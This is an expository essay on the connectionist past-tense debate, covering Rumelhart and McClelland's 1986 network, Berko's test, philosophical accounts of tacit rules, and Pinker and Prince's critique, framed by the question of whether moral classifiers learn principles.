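# The connectionist past-tense debate and whether neural moral classifiers learn principles

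## What it means for a neural network to have a rule

The past-tense debate is a dispute in cognitive science about whether people need mental rules to produce forms such as "walked", or whether a network of simple units can learn to produce them without rules. It began in 1986, when Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* described a small neural network that learned to turn English verbs into their past tenses. Their programme, connectionism (also called parallel distributed processing), explains thought using networks of simple units that learn their connection strengths. Their critics replied that much of thinking consists of applying rules to symbols, and that a network that really mastered the past tense might just be carrying out a rule through its connections.

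Two systems can give the same answers even when one contains a rule that the other lacks. Suppose two computer programs supply the past tenses of the same thousand regular verbs. The first looks up each verb in a stored list of pairs, and the second adds "-ed" to the verb. Their outputs match on all thousand verbs, but the second program uses the same few instructions to produce every answer, so a fault in those instructions would spoil them all. In the first program, each answer depends on its own entry, so a fault in one entry affects only that verb. The programs also differ on verbs outside the list, because the first has nothing to look up while the second can still add "-ed".

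The same question arises for a moral classifier, a trained system that takes a description of an act or situation and returns a moral verdict such as "wrong" or "acceptable". If a classifier labels every case of theft in a test "wrong", its verdicts fit the principle that theft is wrong. But a system that had stored each of those cases, or that reacted to the word "stole", could give the same verdicts. The question is also harder for morality than for verbs, because particularists deny that moral judgement depends on general principles at all, and many proposed principles are contributory, meaning that they count a feature for or against an act without settling the verdict.

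### English past tenses and Berko's test

A regular English verb forms its past tense with "-ed", which speakers pronounce in three ways depending on the verb's last sound. They add a whole syllable after "t" or "d", as in "melted"; a "t" sound after other voiceless consonants, as in "stopped"; and a "d" sound after everything else, including vowels, as in "climbed" and "played". About 180 verbs are irregular. Some stand alone, like "go/went", while others form loose families, like "sing/sang" and "ring/rang". Young children often apply the regular pattern to an irregular verb and say "goed", an error that linguists call overregularisation.

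The classic evidence that children know a rule comes from a 1958 experiment. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, Berko showed children aged four to seven pictures of invented creatures and actions. One card showed a man swinging an object. The experimenter said that the man knew how to "rick", that he was ricking, and that he had done the same thing yesterday, and the child had to finish the sentence "Yesterday he ...". The answers of twelve college graduates set the standard of correctness. A child who says "witches" may have memorised the word, but a child who says "gutches", the plural of an invented bird called a gutch, cannot have done so. Berko argued that such a child knows a rule, even if unconsciously.

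Berko's results give the argument only mixed support. Most children did well on verbs that needed only a "t" or "d" sound, with 73 per cent saying "ricked" and 78 per cent saying "binged". Fewer, 52 per cent, formed the past tense of "spow" correctly, where English phonology allows either sound after the vowel and the child must choose. On verbs that needed an extra syllable, only 33 per cent said "motted" and 31 per cent "bodded", although 73 per cent could produce the real word "melted". For plurals, 91 per cent gave "wugs", but only 36 per cent gave "gutches", the form on which the argument for a rule rests. Berko concluded that the children had simpler rules than adults. Three quarters of the adults, but hardly any children, turned the invented verb "gling" into "glang" or "glung", on the model of similar irregular verbs.

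So the test rules out the idea that children merely store the words they have heard, but it doesn't show how they form new ones. A child could reach "ricked" by applying a rule to "rick", or because "rick" sounds like "kick" and "lick" and the child has heard "kicked" and "licked". Rumelhart and McClelland built a model to test the second kind of explanation.

### Units, weights and errors

A neural network consists of units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, a number that in the simplest networks is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects whether another turns on. In the kind of network that Rumelhart and McClelland used, input units represent the sounds of a verb and output units represent the sounds of its past tense. Output unit *i* computes the sum net_i = Σ_j a_j w_ij, where a_j is the activation of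 input unit *j* and w_ij is the weight of the connection from *j* to *i*. The further this sum rises above the unit's threshold, the more likely the unit is to turn on. After each attempt, the training procedure compares every output unit with the correct answer. If a unit was off and should have been on, the procedure raises the weights from all active input units by a small amount and lowers the threshold by the same amount. If the unit was on and should have been off, it makes the opposite changes. Everything the network learns is stored in its weights and thresholds, and nobody writes in a rule such as "add -ed".

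### Behaving by a rule, realising a rule, stating a rule

"The network has a rule" can therefore mean at least three things, and much of the quarrel came from sliding between them.

The weakest sense is *rule-like behaviour*, which means producing outputs that fit a rule, by whatever process. Rumelhart and McClelland illustrate it with the honeycomb, an example they credit to the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. A rule describes the comb's regular shape, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing against each other, and the wax contains no statement of the rule. The program with a thousand stored pairs also shows rule-like behaviour.

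The *stated rule*, at the other end, is an expression written inside the system, which the system reads and applies. Many linguists and philosophers have thought that speakers have rules of this kind. The philosopher Robert Matthews, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, calls it the "Received View" that knowing a language means having an explicit internal representation of its grammar and using it to speak and understand. Speakers cannot recite most of that grammar. Defenders answer that the mind keeps the rules in a subsystem, or in a code, that only the language machinery can read. Rumelhart and McClelland argued against this view, which they called the "explicit inaccessible rule view".

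The *realised rule* falls between the two. One internal mechanism operates in all the cases the rule covers, although the rule is not written down anywhere. A mechanical coin sorter, for example, contains no instruction about diameters, but every coin rolls past the same row of holes and drops through the first one wide enough. If each coin had a separate hand-set trap instead, the sorting might come out the same, but no single mechanism would produce it.

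Rumelhart and McClelland claimed that lawful behaviour can come from a mechanism in which the rules "are not written in explicit form anywhere". A critic could accept this and still hold that a successful network had a rule, because the claim leaves open whether the network realises a rule without stating it.

### Rules that fit and rules that guide

There was already a dispute in linguistics about whether the middle category means anything. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher Quine (1970) asked readers to imagine two grammars of English, one old-fashioned and Latinate, the other streamlined, that allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* the speech of all the boys, because both describe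 it correctly. But each grammar *guides* only half of them, because a grammar guides speech only if it helps cause it. Neither grammar guides native speakers, who have studied neither, though both fit their speech.

Quine held that a rule guides a person only if the person knows the rule and can state it. A stated rule in the sense used above need not meet this condition, since the system that reads it may be unable to report it. Noam Chomsky and his followers wanted something in between, rules that speakers follow without being able to state them. Quine questioned what evidence could show which rules these were. If two grammars allow the same sentences, no list of sentences that people accept can favour one over the other. His example was a string ABC, which one grammar divides into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. Asking the speaker which division is their own is no help, because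 we do not understand that question until we have a test for it.

Quine allowed for a middle ground, in which an unarticulated system of rules might somehow be implicit in a speaker's mind. He wanted criteria for this, and said to look for them in dispositions to behave that go beyond accepting or rejecting sentences, such as a readiness to make some transformations of a sentence and not others.

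### A hundred sentences or twenty parts

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), the British philosopher Gareth Evans supplied a criterion using a small language with ten names, *a*, *b*, *c* and so on, and ten predicates, *F*, *G*, *H* and so on. Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* stands for John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

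Two theories give the right meaning for all 100 sentences. One is a phrase book of 100 separate statements, each pairing a whole sentence with its meaning. The other has 21 statements. Ten say whom the names stand for, ten say what the predicates mean, and the last says that a sentence is true if and only if the predicate is true of the person named. Like Quine's two grammars, the theories agree on every sentence, but Evans thought that they make different claims about a speaker. Wright (1986) quotes the central passage in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* On Evans's view, a speaker who knows the language through its parts must have twenty inner states, one for each word. Two of these states cause the speaker's response to any given sentence, and each state helps to cause the responses to ten sentences. The phrase-book speaker has 100 separate states, each responsible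 for one response.

We can tell the two speakers apart by how they learn. Suppose someone is taught the ten sentences that join *F* to each name and the nine others that contain *a*. These 19 sentences include all twenty words. A speaker who has learned the parts should now understand the remaining 81 sentences without further teaching, while a phrase-book speaker should understand none of them. We can also tell the speakers apart by what they lose through illness or forgetting. A phrase-book speaker can lose *Fa* and keep the other 99 sentences. A speaker who relies on parts can lose *Fa* only by losing *a*, *F* or both, and so loses ten sentences if one word is lost and 19 if both are.

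Berko's test uses the first method, with invented verbs in place of the 81 untaught sentences. The second method suits networks particularly well because an experimenter can deliberately disable part of a network to see which abilities disappear, a procedure called ablation.

Evans thought that a full account of the speaker's nervous system would settle the matter. Wright objected that this reverses the order of evidence, because we would choose between accounts of the nervous system by asking which one explains the patterns of learning and loss. The objection has some force for networks too. Researchers can read every weight in a network, which no one can do with a brain, but a table of weights does not mark where one mechanism ends and another begins.

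### The common cause

Patterns of learning and loss can mislead us about whether a speaker works sentences out from their parts. Suppose a speaker stores 100 sentences separately but keeps the ten that contain *a* side by side, so that one small injury destroys all ten. The speaker would seem to have lost a word, even though only whole sentences were stored. Or suppose a learner works out the untaught sentences from their parts once, writes all 100 in a phrase book, and from then on only looks them up. The learner used the parts to learn the sentences but no longer uses them.

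The philosopher Martin Davies tightened Evans's proposal by requiring a common cause behind the related abilities. On his account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single mechanism explains all the steps from input to output that fit the corresponding pattern, such as every response to a sentence containing *a*. Davies called this property causal systematicity, and it is the standard for a realised rule. The system need not contain the rule in written form. Learning and loss count as evidence for the common cause, but the speaker with the neatly shelved phrase book fails the standard no matter which abilities an injury removes.

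The requirement also helps with a mismatch Wright noticed between the 20 states of Evans's speaker and the 21 statements of the theory. The extra statement describes how names and predicates combine. Evans defined knowledge of each word as a readiness to understand sentences containing it, given knowledge of the other word, so the 20 states already included the ability to combine words. Wright concluded that Evans had not given a satisfactory reading of the theory. With a common cause as the standard, it is a factual question whether a single combining mechanism serves all 100 sentences or each predicate has its own. If there is a single mechanism, one fault could disable the whole language while leaving the states for all 20 words intact. The past-tense rule resembles this 21st statement more than it resembles any word, because "add -ed" is an operation that should work on every regular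 verb.

Wright had a deeper worry. Even if one inner state lies behind ten abilities, why should we say that the state carries the information that *a* stands for John? We could keep the phrase book as our account of meaning and add a causal note about which abilities share a state. Similarly, one mechanism might operate whenever a moral classifier condemns promise-breaking, but that mechanism might respond either to broken promises or to the word "promised".

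Having a realised rule also does not amount to having a belief. Wright uses Evans's example of a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. A person who believes that the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but may also keep it from the children, serve it to an enemy, or eat a little each day to build up resistance. The rat's state only leads it to avoid the food. A speaker's grasp of the meaning of *a* is similarly limited, since the speaker uses it only to understand sentences containing *a*. Likewise, saying that a classifier has a realised rule against theft is a claim about its mechanism and leaves open whether the system believes anything.

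The idea of "one mechanism" is hard to apply to many neural networks because they use distributed representation, which codes each item as a pattern over many units, each of which also helps to code other items. The same weights then contribute to the past tenses of "walk", "talk" and "go", in different proportions. Whether "walk" and "talk" share a mechanism that "go" lacks may sometimes be a matter of degree, and Davies himself held that descriptions of networks in terms of tacit knowledge are only approximately true. Wright's alternative to Evans is more permissive. He compares a speaker to a homing pigeon that embodies a navigation program, and sees no reason why each statement of the program should match exactly one physical state.

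Connectionists have drawn different conclusions from this. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* describes a standard view, due to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, on which a theory made of rules describes an idealised part of what a network does, but the network has neither explicit nor tacit knowledge of those rules. It contrasts this with a "rogue" model, in which two systems, or two aspects of one system, work together and one of them embodies the rules. A list of correct answers cannot show which view is right, and a general contest between rules and networks may not either. Hahn and Chater (1998), who compared rule-based explanations with explanations from similarity to remembered examples, warn that both families are so varied that each can accommodate a wide range of data. They suggest that experiments may only be able to test particular models of each kind.

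## Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network of 1986

Rumelhart and McClelland chose the past tense because other researchers often cited it as evidence that children learn rules. They argued against the "explicit inaccessible rule view". On this view, an inborn device proposes rules, considering only those that a human language could have, and drops the ones that don't fit what the child hears. Rumelhart and McClelland proposed instead a mechanism that produces lawful results with no rule written in it, as the wax in a honeycomb does.

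Rumelhart and McClelland accepted that rules describe people's behaviour fairly closely, and they expected rules to be even more useful for describing how people produce and judge sentences. They denied only that we must suppose a stored copy of the rules to explain the behaviour. They also noted that the descriptions can be loose. In earlier experiments, people perceived letters more accurately in strings like SLET, which follow spelling rules, than in random strings, but they did just as well with strings like SLNT, which break those rules. An earlier network of theirs, with units for words and letters but none for spelling patterns, gave the same result.

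### Three stages in children

Psychologists at the time described three stages in how English-speaking children learn the past tense. At first a child uses only a few past tenses, mostly common irregular forms such as "came" and "went", and usually gets them right. Later the child uses many more, mostly regular, and can add "-ed" to an invented verb, but now sometimes says "comed" or "camed" instead of "came". Eventually the child uses the correct irregular forms again and still adds the regular ending to new verbs. A graph of accuracy on irregular verbs over time is therefore U-shaped.

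"Comed" looks like strong evidence for a rule, because children do not hear it from adults. But these errors disappear gradually, over several years, and one child may use "came", "comed" and "camed" in a single conversation. Rumelhart and McClelland thought this mixture was puzzling if children learn by acquiring a rule. They set out to reproduce both the U shape and the gradual change in a network.

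### Turning a word into features

All the learning in their model happens in a pattern associator, a network that learns to turn input patterns into output patterns by adjusting the connections between its input and output units. Verbs vary in length but the network has a fixed number of units, so Rumelhart and McClelland needed a code that could represent any verb on the same units.

The code first breaks a word into overlapping triples, each made of one sound and its two neighbours. If # marks the edge of a word, "cat" becomes #ka, kat and at#. Rumelhart and McClelland called these triples Wickelphones, after Wickelgren, who proposed the scheme in 1969. No unit records the order of the triples, but the overlaps preserve it well enough in practice. "Slit" and "silt" have no triple in common. The last triple contains the verb's final sound, which determines whether the regular ending is "t",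 "d" or an extra syllable.

A network with one unit for every triple would have been too large. With 35 distinct sounds there are 42,875 triples, not counting those at the edges of words, and connecting them all would take about two billion weights. The triples were also too specific for learning about one to carry over to another. So the model describes each sound by four properties: its broad type (such as vowel or interrupted consonant), a subdivision of that type, its place in the mouth, and whether it is voiced or, for a vowel, long. Each unit stands for a combination of three properties, one from each sound in a triple, which Rumelhart and McClelland called a Wickelfeature. There are 1,210 possible Wickelfeatures, but many carry redundant information, and the model uses only 460.

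Each triple switches on 16 of the 460 units. For instance, the middle triple of "came" switches on the unit for a vowel between two interrupted consonants, as does the middle triple of "bid". "Came" has three triples, so it switches on 48 units, or fewer if its triples switch on some of the same units.

The model then blurs this code. When a unit comes on, the encoder also turns on most of the units that share its middle property and one of its two outer properties. It includes each extra unit with a probability of 0.9, but makes the random choice only once, so a triple always gets the same code. Blurring makes the codes of similar words overlap more, so that learning about one verb affects others like it, but too much would make different verbs indistinguishable.

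Rumelhart and McClelland also chose the code, partly to provide a natural basis for generalising from present to past tense, so some of the network's success is due to the code and not to learning. They claimed only that the code was sufficient for the past tenses of the 500 most frequent English verbs. Critics soon attacked the code.

### How the network answers and learns

The network connects each of its 460 input units to each of its 460 output units, which makes 211,600 weights, all starting at zero. Output unit *i* computes the weighted sum net_i introduced earlier and then turns on with the probability

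p(a_i = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net_i − θ_i)/T)).

Here θ_i is the unit's threshold and *T*, called the temperature, sets how randomly the unit responds. A unit whose sum equals its threshold has an even chance of turning on. If *T* is 15, a sum 45 above the threshold gives a chance of about 95 per cent, and a sum 45 below it gives about 5 per cent. The randomness lets the same network give different answers on different occasions. It also slows learning, so the regular verbs interfere with the irregular ones for longer.

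If t_i is the correct value for an output unit, each weight changes by η(t_i − a_i)a_j and the threshold changes by −η(t_i − a_i), where η is the step size and equals 1 in all the simulations. This is the perceptron convergence procedure, which Rumelhart and McClelland took from Rosenblatt's 1962 work. For units without randomness, it always finds weights that give the right answers if such weights exist.

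"Look" and "stop" show why learning one regular verb helps with another. "Look" ends in the triple for a "k" at the end of a word, while "looked" ends in the triples for a "k" followed by a "t" and for a "t" at the end of a word. The network must learn to switch off the features of the old ending and switch on those of the new one. "Stop" needs nearly the same change, because "p" and "k" differ only in where the mouth forms them. Many of the weight changes that help the network produce "looked" therefore also help it produce "stopped".

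The network's output is a set of active features, which may not match any possible word exactly. A separate decoder, which does not learn, searches for the sounds that best account for them. During training, Rumelhart and McClelland limited the decoder to a short list of candidates. For "give" these were "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved", and the decoder assigned each a strength that roughly reflected its share of the active features. They estimated that letting the decoder build any string of sounds throughout training would have taken over three years of computer time. The training results therefore show only which of a few expected answers was strongest, and could have missed an unexpected one.

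### The rule of 78

The past-tense network has 211,600 weights, too many to follow by eye, so Rumelhart and McClelland first worked through a network with eight input and eight output units. Each input pattern has three active units: one from units 1, 2 and 3, one from units 4, 5 and 6, and one from units 7 and 8. The rule is to keep the first two active units and swap 7 for 8 or 8 for 7, so that 247 becomes 248 and 358 becomes 357. A network of this size can reliably store at most eight unrelated pairs, but it learned all 18 patterns that fit the rule because what it learned about some of them also worked for the others.

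They then added an exception, in which 147 stays as 147, to represent an irregular verb. They first trained the network on only the exception and the regular pair 258 to 257, presenting each 20 times. They then trained it on all 18 patterns, 17 of them regular. Rumelhart and McClelland printed the weights at four points in training. Adding the weights from input units 1, 4 and 7 gives the network's response to the exception at each point. For a correct answer, the sum should be positive at output unit 7 and negative at output unit 8.

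| Training completed | Sum at unit 7 | Sum at unit 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 passes through the two pairs | +36 | −33 |
| 10 further passes through all 18 patterns | −13 | +14 |
| 40 passes through all 18 patterns | −8 | +17 |
| 500 passes through all 18 patterns | +49 | −49 |

The network at first gets the exception right, but it has learned only two separate pairs and can't generalise to new patterns. After ten passes through the full set, it treats the exception as regular and favours 148, the small network's equivalent of "comed", because in each pass 17 patterns push the weights towards the swap and only one pushes against it. Once the network makes few mistakes on the regular patterns, those patterns change the weights very little, and the remaining errors on the exception can gradually reshape the weights.

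The final weights let one network handle both the rule and the exception. Input unit 7 has a weight of −92 to output unit 7, which pushes that output towards off, as the swap requires. Units 1 and 4 have weights of +71 and +70 to the same output, which together outweigh the −92, so 147 remains 147. In the regular pattern 247, unit 2 contributes −28 in place of unit 1's +71, so the total is −50 and the swap goes ahead.

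This small network seems to have a realised rule. Nobody wrote the rule in, but the same four weights, which link input units 7 and 8 to output units 7 and 8, contribute to the swap in all 17 regular patterns. Without them, those two output units would receive the same input for 247 as for 248, so the network would have to give both patterns the same ending. Rumelhart and McClelland did not report a comparable analysis of the large network, where many more weights contribute to every answer.

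### Ten verbs, then 420

For the main simulation, Rumelhart and McClelland took 506 verbs from a standard list of word frequencies. The ten most frequent were "come", "get", "give", "look", "take", "go", "have", "make", "live" and "feel", of which only "look" and "live" are regular. The next 410 included 334 regular and 76 irregular verbs. They held back the 86 least frequent, 72 regular and 14 irregular, for a final test.

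They trained the network on the ten frequent verbs for 10 cycles, then added the 410 others and trained it on all 420 for another 190 cycles. This reduced the share of irregular verbs from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. They reasoned that a child hears all kinds of verbs from the start but can learn past tenses only for verbs already familiar in the present tense, and that the most frequent verbs become familiar first.

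The network did equally well on regular and irregular verbs during the first ten cycles. From the eleventh cycle, its performance dropped on the frequent irregular verbs but not on the frequent regular ones. The correct irregular forms had reached a strength of over 0.5, but regularised forms such as "gived" and "gaved" became stronger and remained so until about the thirtieth cycle. The correct forms then became the stronger ones again and kept improving, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. It had produced the U-shaped curve, with a slow recovery, although every past tense it was trained on was correct.

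How much this explains about children depends on the training schedule. The drop began exactly when Rumelhart and McClelland added 410 mostly regular verbs at once. They acknowledged that their schedule exaggerated both the contrast between early and late learning and the suddenness of the change, but argued that young children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point, which would look abrupt on a scale of years. Critics did not accept this defence. The results also came from a single long run, so they don't show how much the curve would vary between runs.

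### Which verbs went wrong

The U shape alone is weak evidence, since the training schedule nearly guarantees it. The network's specific errors are a better test, because the designers did not set up the training to produce them.

In a 1982 study by Bybee and Slobin, preschool children supplied the past tenses of 33 verbs. The children tended to leave verbs ending in "t" or "d" unchanged, extending the pattern of verbs such as "hit" and "cut". They gave 157 unchanged forms and 42 with a regular ending for these verbs, compared with 34 unchanged and 203 regular forms for the others. Rumelhart and McClelland examined 27 of the same verbs in their network. Between cycles 21 and 30, unchanged forms of verbs ending in "t" or "d" had an average strength of 0.41, against 0.32 for regularised forms. For other verbs, the averages were 0.11 and 0.52. A learner with only the rule "add -ed" would not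 show this difference between the two groups of verbs.

The match was looser for verbs that change their vowel. In recordings of 31 preschoolers, the children regularised verbs like "blow/blew" most often, and verbs like "feel/felt" (13 per cent) and "catch/caught" (10 per cent) least often. The network's ranking was similar, especially in its first few cycles with the larger set, but the differences between kinds of verb were smaller. It regularised verbs like "break/broke" too readily. Rumelhart and McClelland suggested that this was because the network was trained on all 410 medium-frequency verbs equally often, whereas children hear verbs like "break" more than verbs like "sing".

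Bybee and Slobin had proposed that "blew" is hard because children struggle to recognise "blow" and "blew" as forms of the same verb. The network always received the two forms together, so its difficulty with "blew" must have another source. Rumelhart and McClelland attributed it to how unusual the change is. "Felt" ends in "t", like many regular past tenses, while "blew" has little in common with other past tenses. Children might still have the problem Bybee and Slobin described, but the network shows that the ranking can arise without it.

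Rumelhart and McClelland also compared the network with children on double errors like "wented" and "camed", which add the regular ending to a form that is already past. The psychologist Stan Kuczaj had found in 1977 that these become more common relative to errors like "goed" as children get older. The network showed the same trend, and the two kinds of error were about equally strong after 100 cycles. It also yielded the prediction, untested at the time, that double errors should be relatively common for verbs like "come/came", whose last sound stays the same, and rare for verbs like "sleep/slept", where the vowel change and the regular ending both affect the end of the word.

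### Eighty-six unseen verbs

For the final test, Rumelhart and McClelland fixed the weights and presented the network with the 86 verbs it had not been trained on. It got 92 per cent of the output features right for regular verbs and 84 per cent for irregular ones. Guessing would get 50 per cent right, and a few wrong features can change a word, so these figures are less impressive than they look. In a stricter test, they let the decoder build any string of sounds and counted only responses with a strength of at least 0.2.

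Of the 72 regular verbs, 48 received the correct past tense as their only response above that threshold. Another 12 received it alongside at least one wrong form. On the strengths that Rumelhart and McClelland listed, the correct form was the strongest response for seven of these 12. For "mail", the network gave "mailed" a strength of 0.38 and "membled" 0.23, but for "tour" it gave "toureder" 0.31 and "toured" 0.25. Six verbs received only wrong responses, including "typted" for "type" and "slept" for "slip". The last six, "jump", "pump", "soak", "warm", "trail" and "glare", received no response above the threshold. If only the strongest response counts, the network was right on 55 of the 72 verbs, or 76 per cent.

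Rumelhart and McClelland were right that the network had learned something general. It never chose the wrong version of the regular ending, such as a "d" sound where English requires a "t". But it did less well on regular verbs ending in a voiceless consonant, producing only the correct form for 17 of 30, compared with 22 of the 29 ending in a voiced consonant or a vowel. It gave seven of the 30 a double ending, as in "dripted" and "stepted". A program that adds "-ed" would have no more trouble with "jump" than with "look". Some of the network's trouble may come from the decoder, though, since the correct form of "jump" was among several weak candidates, each with a strength of about 0.1.

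For most of the 14 irregular verbs, the network produced a regularised form, such as "catched" or "teared", as we would expect from a person who had never heard the correct one. But it also produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", on the model of verbs like "sleep" and "swing", though the regularised forms were slightly stronger (0.34 to 0.33 for "weeped" and 0.28 to 0.23 for "clinged"). The same sensitivity to families of similar verbs led to the error "slept" for "slip". So one set of weights had picked up both the regular pattern and some of the smaller patterns among the exceptions.

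Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that people would be unlikely to say "membled" or "toureder". They suggested that extra connections among the output units might filter out such answers but had not yet built them. They also pointed out that the children in Berko's experiment gave regular past tenses for only 51 per cent of her invented verbs, and concluded that the network was not much worse than speakers of comparable experience. This comparison favours the network because, by their own account, its performance at the end of training corresponded to the last of the three stages, in which children apply the regular form to new words. An overall success rate also does not distinguish a mistake a child might make from a form like "membled".

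### One procedure for every verb

Rumelhart and McClelland made a bolder claim in their conclusion than in their opening, writing that they could account for the learning of the past tense without treating a rule as "anything more than a description of the language". On their account, a child need not work out what the rules are, or even that there are any. The child also doesn't have to decide whether a verb is regular, or whether to retrieve a stored past tense or construct a new one. The same procedure applies to "walk", "go" and a verb heard for the first time. The network produces "comed" because the effect of many similar verbs on its weights outweighs the little it has learned about "come".

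Rumelhart and McClelland also considered describing the trained network as a single large rule for turning base forms into past tenses, or as a store of memorised pairs that generalises as it goes. They thought neither description was quite right, because the network keeps all its associations in the same weights, where similar ones blend and reinforce each other. If no verbs had similar codes, the network would not generalise at all.

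The results support a limited version of the conclusion. A network with no stated rule reproduced several detailed patterns in children's errors and gave the correct past tense for most regular verbs it had never seen. This is good evidence against the argument that only a stored rule could explain such behaviour. But it doesn't establish that a rule is only a description, because a realised rule isn't written anywhere either. A procedure shared by "walk" and "go" is too broad to count as the regular rule. Testing whether the network realised that rule would require looking within the shared weights for a narrower mechanism that operates across the regular verbs, as the four weights do in the rule of 78.

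## Pinker and Prince's critique and the networks built in reply

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Steven Pinker of MIT and Alan Prince of Brandeis University replied in detail to Rumelhart and McClelland's claim that a child could learn the past tense without rules. Pinker and Prince praised the network for being more explicit than almost any earlier theory of how children learn language. They also rejected some quick dismissals of it, such as the suggestion that it must contain rules after all. But they concluded that it failed as a theory of what speakers know and how children come to know it.

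Some of Pinker and Prince's objections concern the network's code for sounds or its training schedule, and a modeller could hope to answer these with a better code or a more realistic schedule. Their deeper objections apply to any network that links features of the present tense directly to features of the past tense.

### A code that loses words and permits reversals

The network represents a word as an unordered set of overlapping triples of sounds, and two words can have the same set. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "albal" means "straight" and "albalbal" means "ramrod straight". Both break into #al, alb, lba, bal and al#, so the network would receive the same input for each. This objection is valid but limited, since Rumelhart and McClelland had claimed only that the code was good enough for their English verbs.

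The code also permits rules that no known language uses to form a past tense or a plural. Pinker and Prince pointed out that the network could learn to reverse the sounds of a word, so that "pit" becomes "tip" and "brag" becomes "garb", as easily as it could learn to leave the word unchanged. Copying a word requires a strong connection from each triple ABC to the same triple in the output, and reversing it requires an equally strong connection from ABC to CBA. All the weights start at zero, so neither pattern has an advantage.

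Pinker and Prince argued from the symmetry of the code and did not report a simulation. Their argument also assumes that languages lack reversals because people can't represent them mentally. If so, the network's success with English is weaker evidence than it appears, because a learner that picks up almost any pattern doesn't explain why human languages use so few of them.

### Ring, wring and "any word"

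"Ring" and "wring" sound the same, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". The network receives only sounds, so it must treat them as one verb. The same problem arises with "lie", whose past tense is "lied" or "lay" depending on the meaning.

An obvious remedy is to add features of meaning to the input. Pinker and Prince thought this would mislead the network, because verbs with similar meanings would then tend to get similar past tenses. "Hit", "strike" and "slap" are close in meaning, but their past tenses are "hit", "struck" and "slapped". "Stand" and "understand" differ in meaning but form their past tenses in the same way. On their view, "ring" and "wring" can have different past tenses simply because they are different words, and a system that represents a word only as a bundle of features has nothing that stands for the word itself. They added that regular past tenses of verbs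 made from nouns, such as "flied out" in baseball, raise the same difficulty.

The network also has no variables, meaning placeholders that any word can fill. The regular rule needs one because it adds an ending to any verb stem, whatever its sounds. The network instead learns connections from particular sounds to particular endings, so a new verb gets the right ending only if it sounds enough like familiar ones. Pinker and Prince gave a clearer example, reduplication, which many languages use to form words by copying a stem, roughly as in "boom-boom". A network of this kind can memorise many examples, but it cannot learn to copy stems in general because it has no single representation of a stem.

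For the same reason, the network has no built-in way to keep "kill" intact inside "killed". Adding the ending replaces the last triple in "kill" with two others. The network has to learn to keep the rest of the word, feature by feature, just as it has to learn the vowel change in "sing/sang".

This objection matters most for whether the network has a realised rule, because one mechanism can cover all regular verbs only if it works regardless of what else the verb contains. The direct evidence in 1988 was modest. Pinker and Prince noticed that the six unseen verbs for which the network gave no clear response resembled each other, as "jump" and "pump" do, or resembled verbs it got wrong, as "soak" resembles "smoke". We would expect this pattern if the network's knowledge depended on particular sounds, though the decoder may also have contributed.

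### Blends

The network produced "slept" for "slip", "sept" for "sip" and "brawned" for "brown", each time combining a vowel change with an ending. It computes each feature of the output separately, so patterns learned from different verbs can affect different parts of the same word. A system that applied rules to whole words would produce complete candidates, such as "slipped" and a form with a changed vowel, and choose between them.

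Pinker and Prince compared these blends to an error in vision: people who glimpse a blue circle and a red triangle may report a red circle and a blue triangle. In both cases the system has the right features but loses track of which belong together. They admitted it was unclear how much of the blending came from the network and how much from its makeshift decoder. A better decoder might remove "membled", but it might also remove blends the network needs to produce correct forms like "felt", which combine a vowel change with an added "t".

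Pinker and Prince also objected to treating the past tense in isolation. The choice between a "t" and a "d" sound in "walked" and "jogged" recurs in adjectives such as "hooked" and "horned", and the choice between "s" and "z" in plurals, possessives and verbs follows the same pattern of voicing. If each kind of word had its own network, children would have to learn this pattern about ten times, whereas a grammar with a separate component for sound needs it only once. This argument supports dividing the work among several mechanisms, and it would hold even if the past-tense network made no errors.

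### How many unseen verbs did the network get wrong?

Pinker and Prince reported that the network failed on 24 of the 72 unseen regular verbs, or 33 per cent. This strict count includes 12 verbs for which both the correct form and a wrong one passed the threshold. If we don't count those as failures, the network failed on 12 of the 72, or 17 per cent.

They then separated errors a person might make from errors no person would. They judged 20 of the 24 failures to be serious: the six verbs with no response and 14 with forms such as "squakt" for "squat" or "typeded" for "type". Their lists of the 14 include "smoke" twice, so the number of serious failures may be 19.

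Rumelhart and McClelland compared their network with the children in Berko's experiments. Pinker and Prince replied that such experiments tend to underestimate what children know, and that children grow into adults who never hesitate over the past tense of "soak" or "glare". They argued that a theory should explain correct performance before it gets credit for matching errors. They compared the network to a model of a car engine that does nothing, which reproduces the engine's failure to start on cold mornings but not its running.

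The adult standard seems fair for a network at the last of the three stages, and even by the lenient count, the network gives no correct answer for 12 ordinary verbs.

### Where the stages came from

The network's U-shaped curve depended on a sudden jump in the share of regular verbs in its training vocabulary, from 20 to 80 per cent. Pinker and Prince looked for a similar jump in records of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, whose speech the psychologist Roger Brown had sampled at five stages.

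About half of the children's verbs were regular throughout, with averages between 44 and 54 per cent at the five stages. Adam's share of regular verbs rose from 43 to 55 per cent as he began to make errors like "goed", and his recorded verb vocabulary nearly doubled at the same time. But Eve's share fell from 51 to 45 per cent at the equivalent point. Three children make a small sample, but in none did the share rise nearly as sharply as it did in the network's training.

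Plurals provide stronger evidence because almost all English nouns are regular, so irregular forms never dominate a child's plurals. Yet children still go from correct forms to errors. Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots".

Pinker and Prince suggested two possible causes of the change other than vocabulary. A mechanism for learning rules might start working later than memory does, or young children might know "come" and "came" without yet realising that they are forms of one verb, which would leave them no pairs from which to learn a pattern. They thought the second was likelier. It would undermine the network's explanation of the stages, but it would not by itself show that children learn a rule, because a network could also start learning only once it had pairs to learn from.

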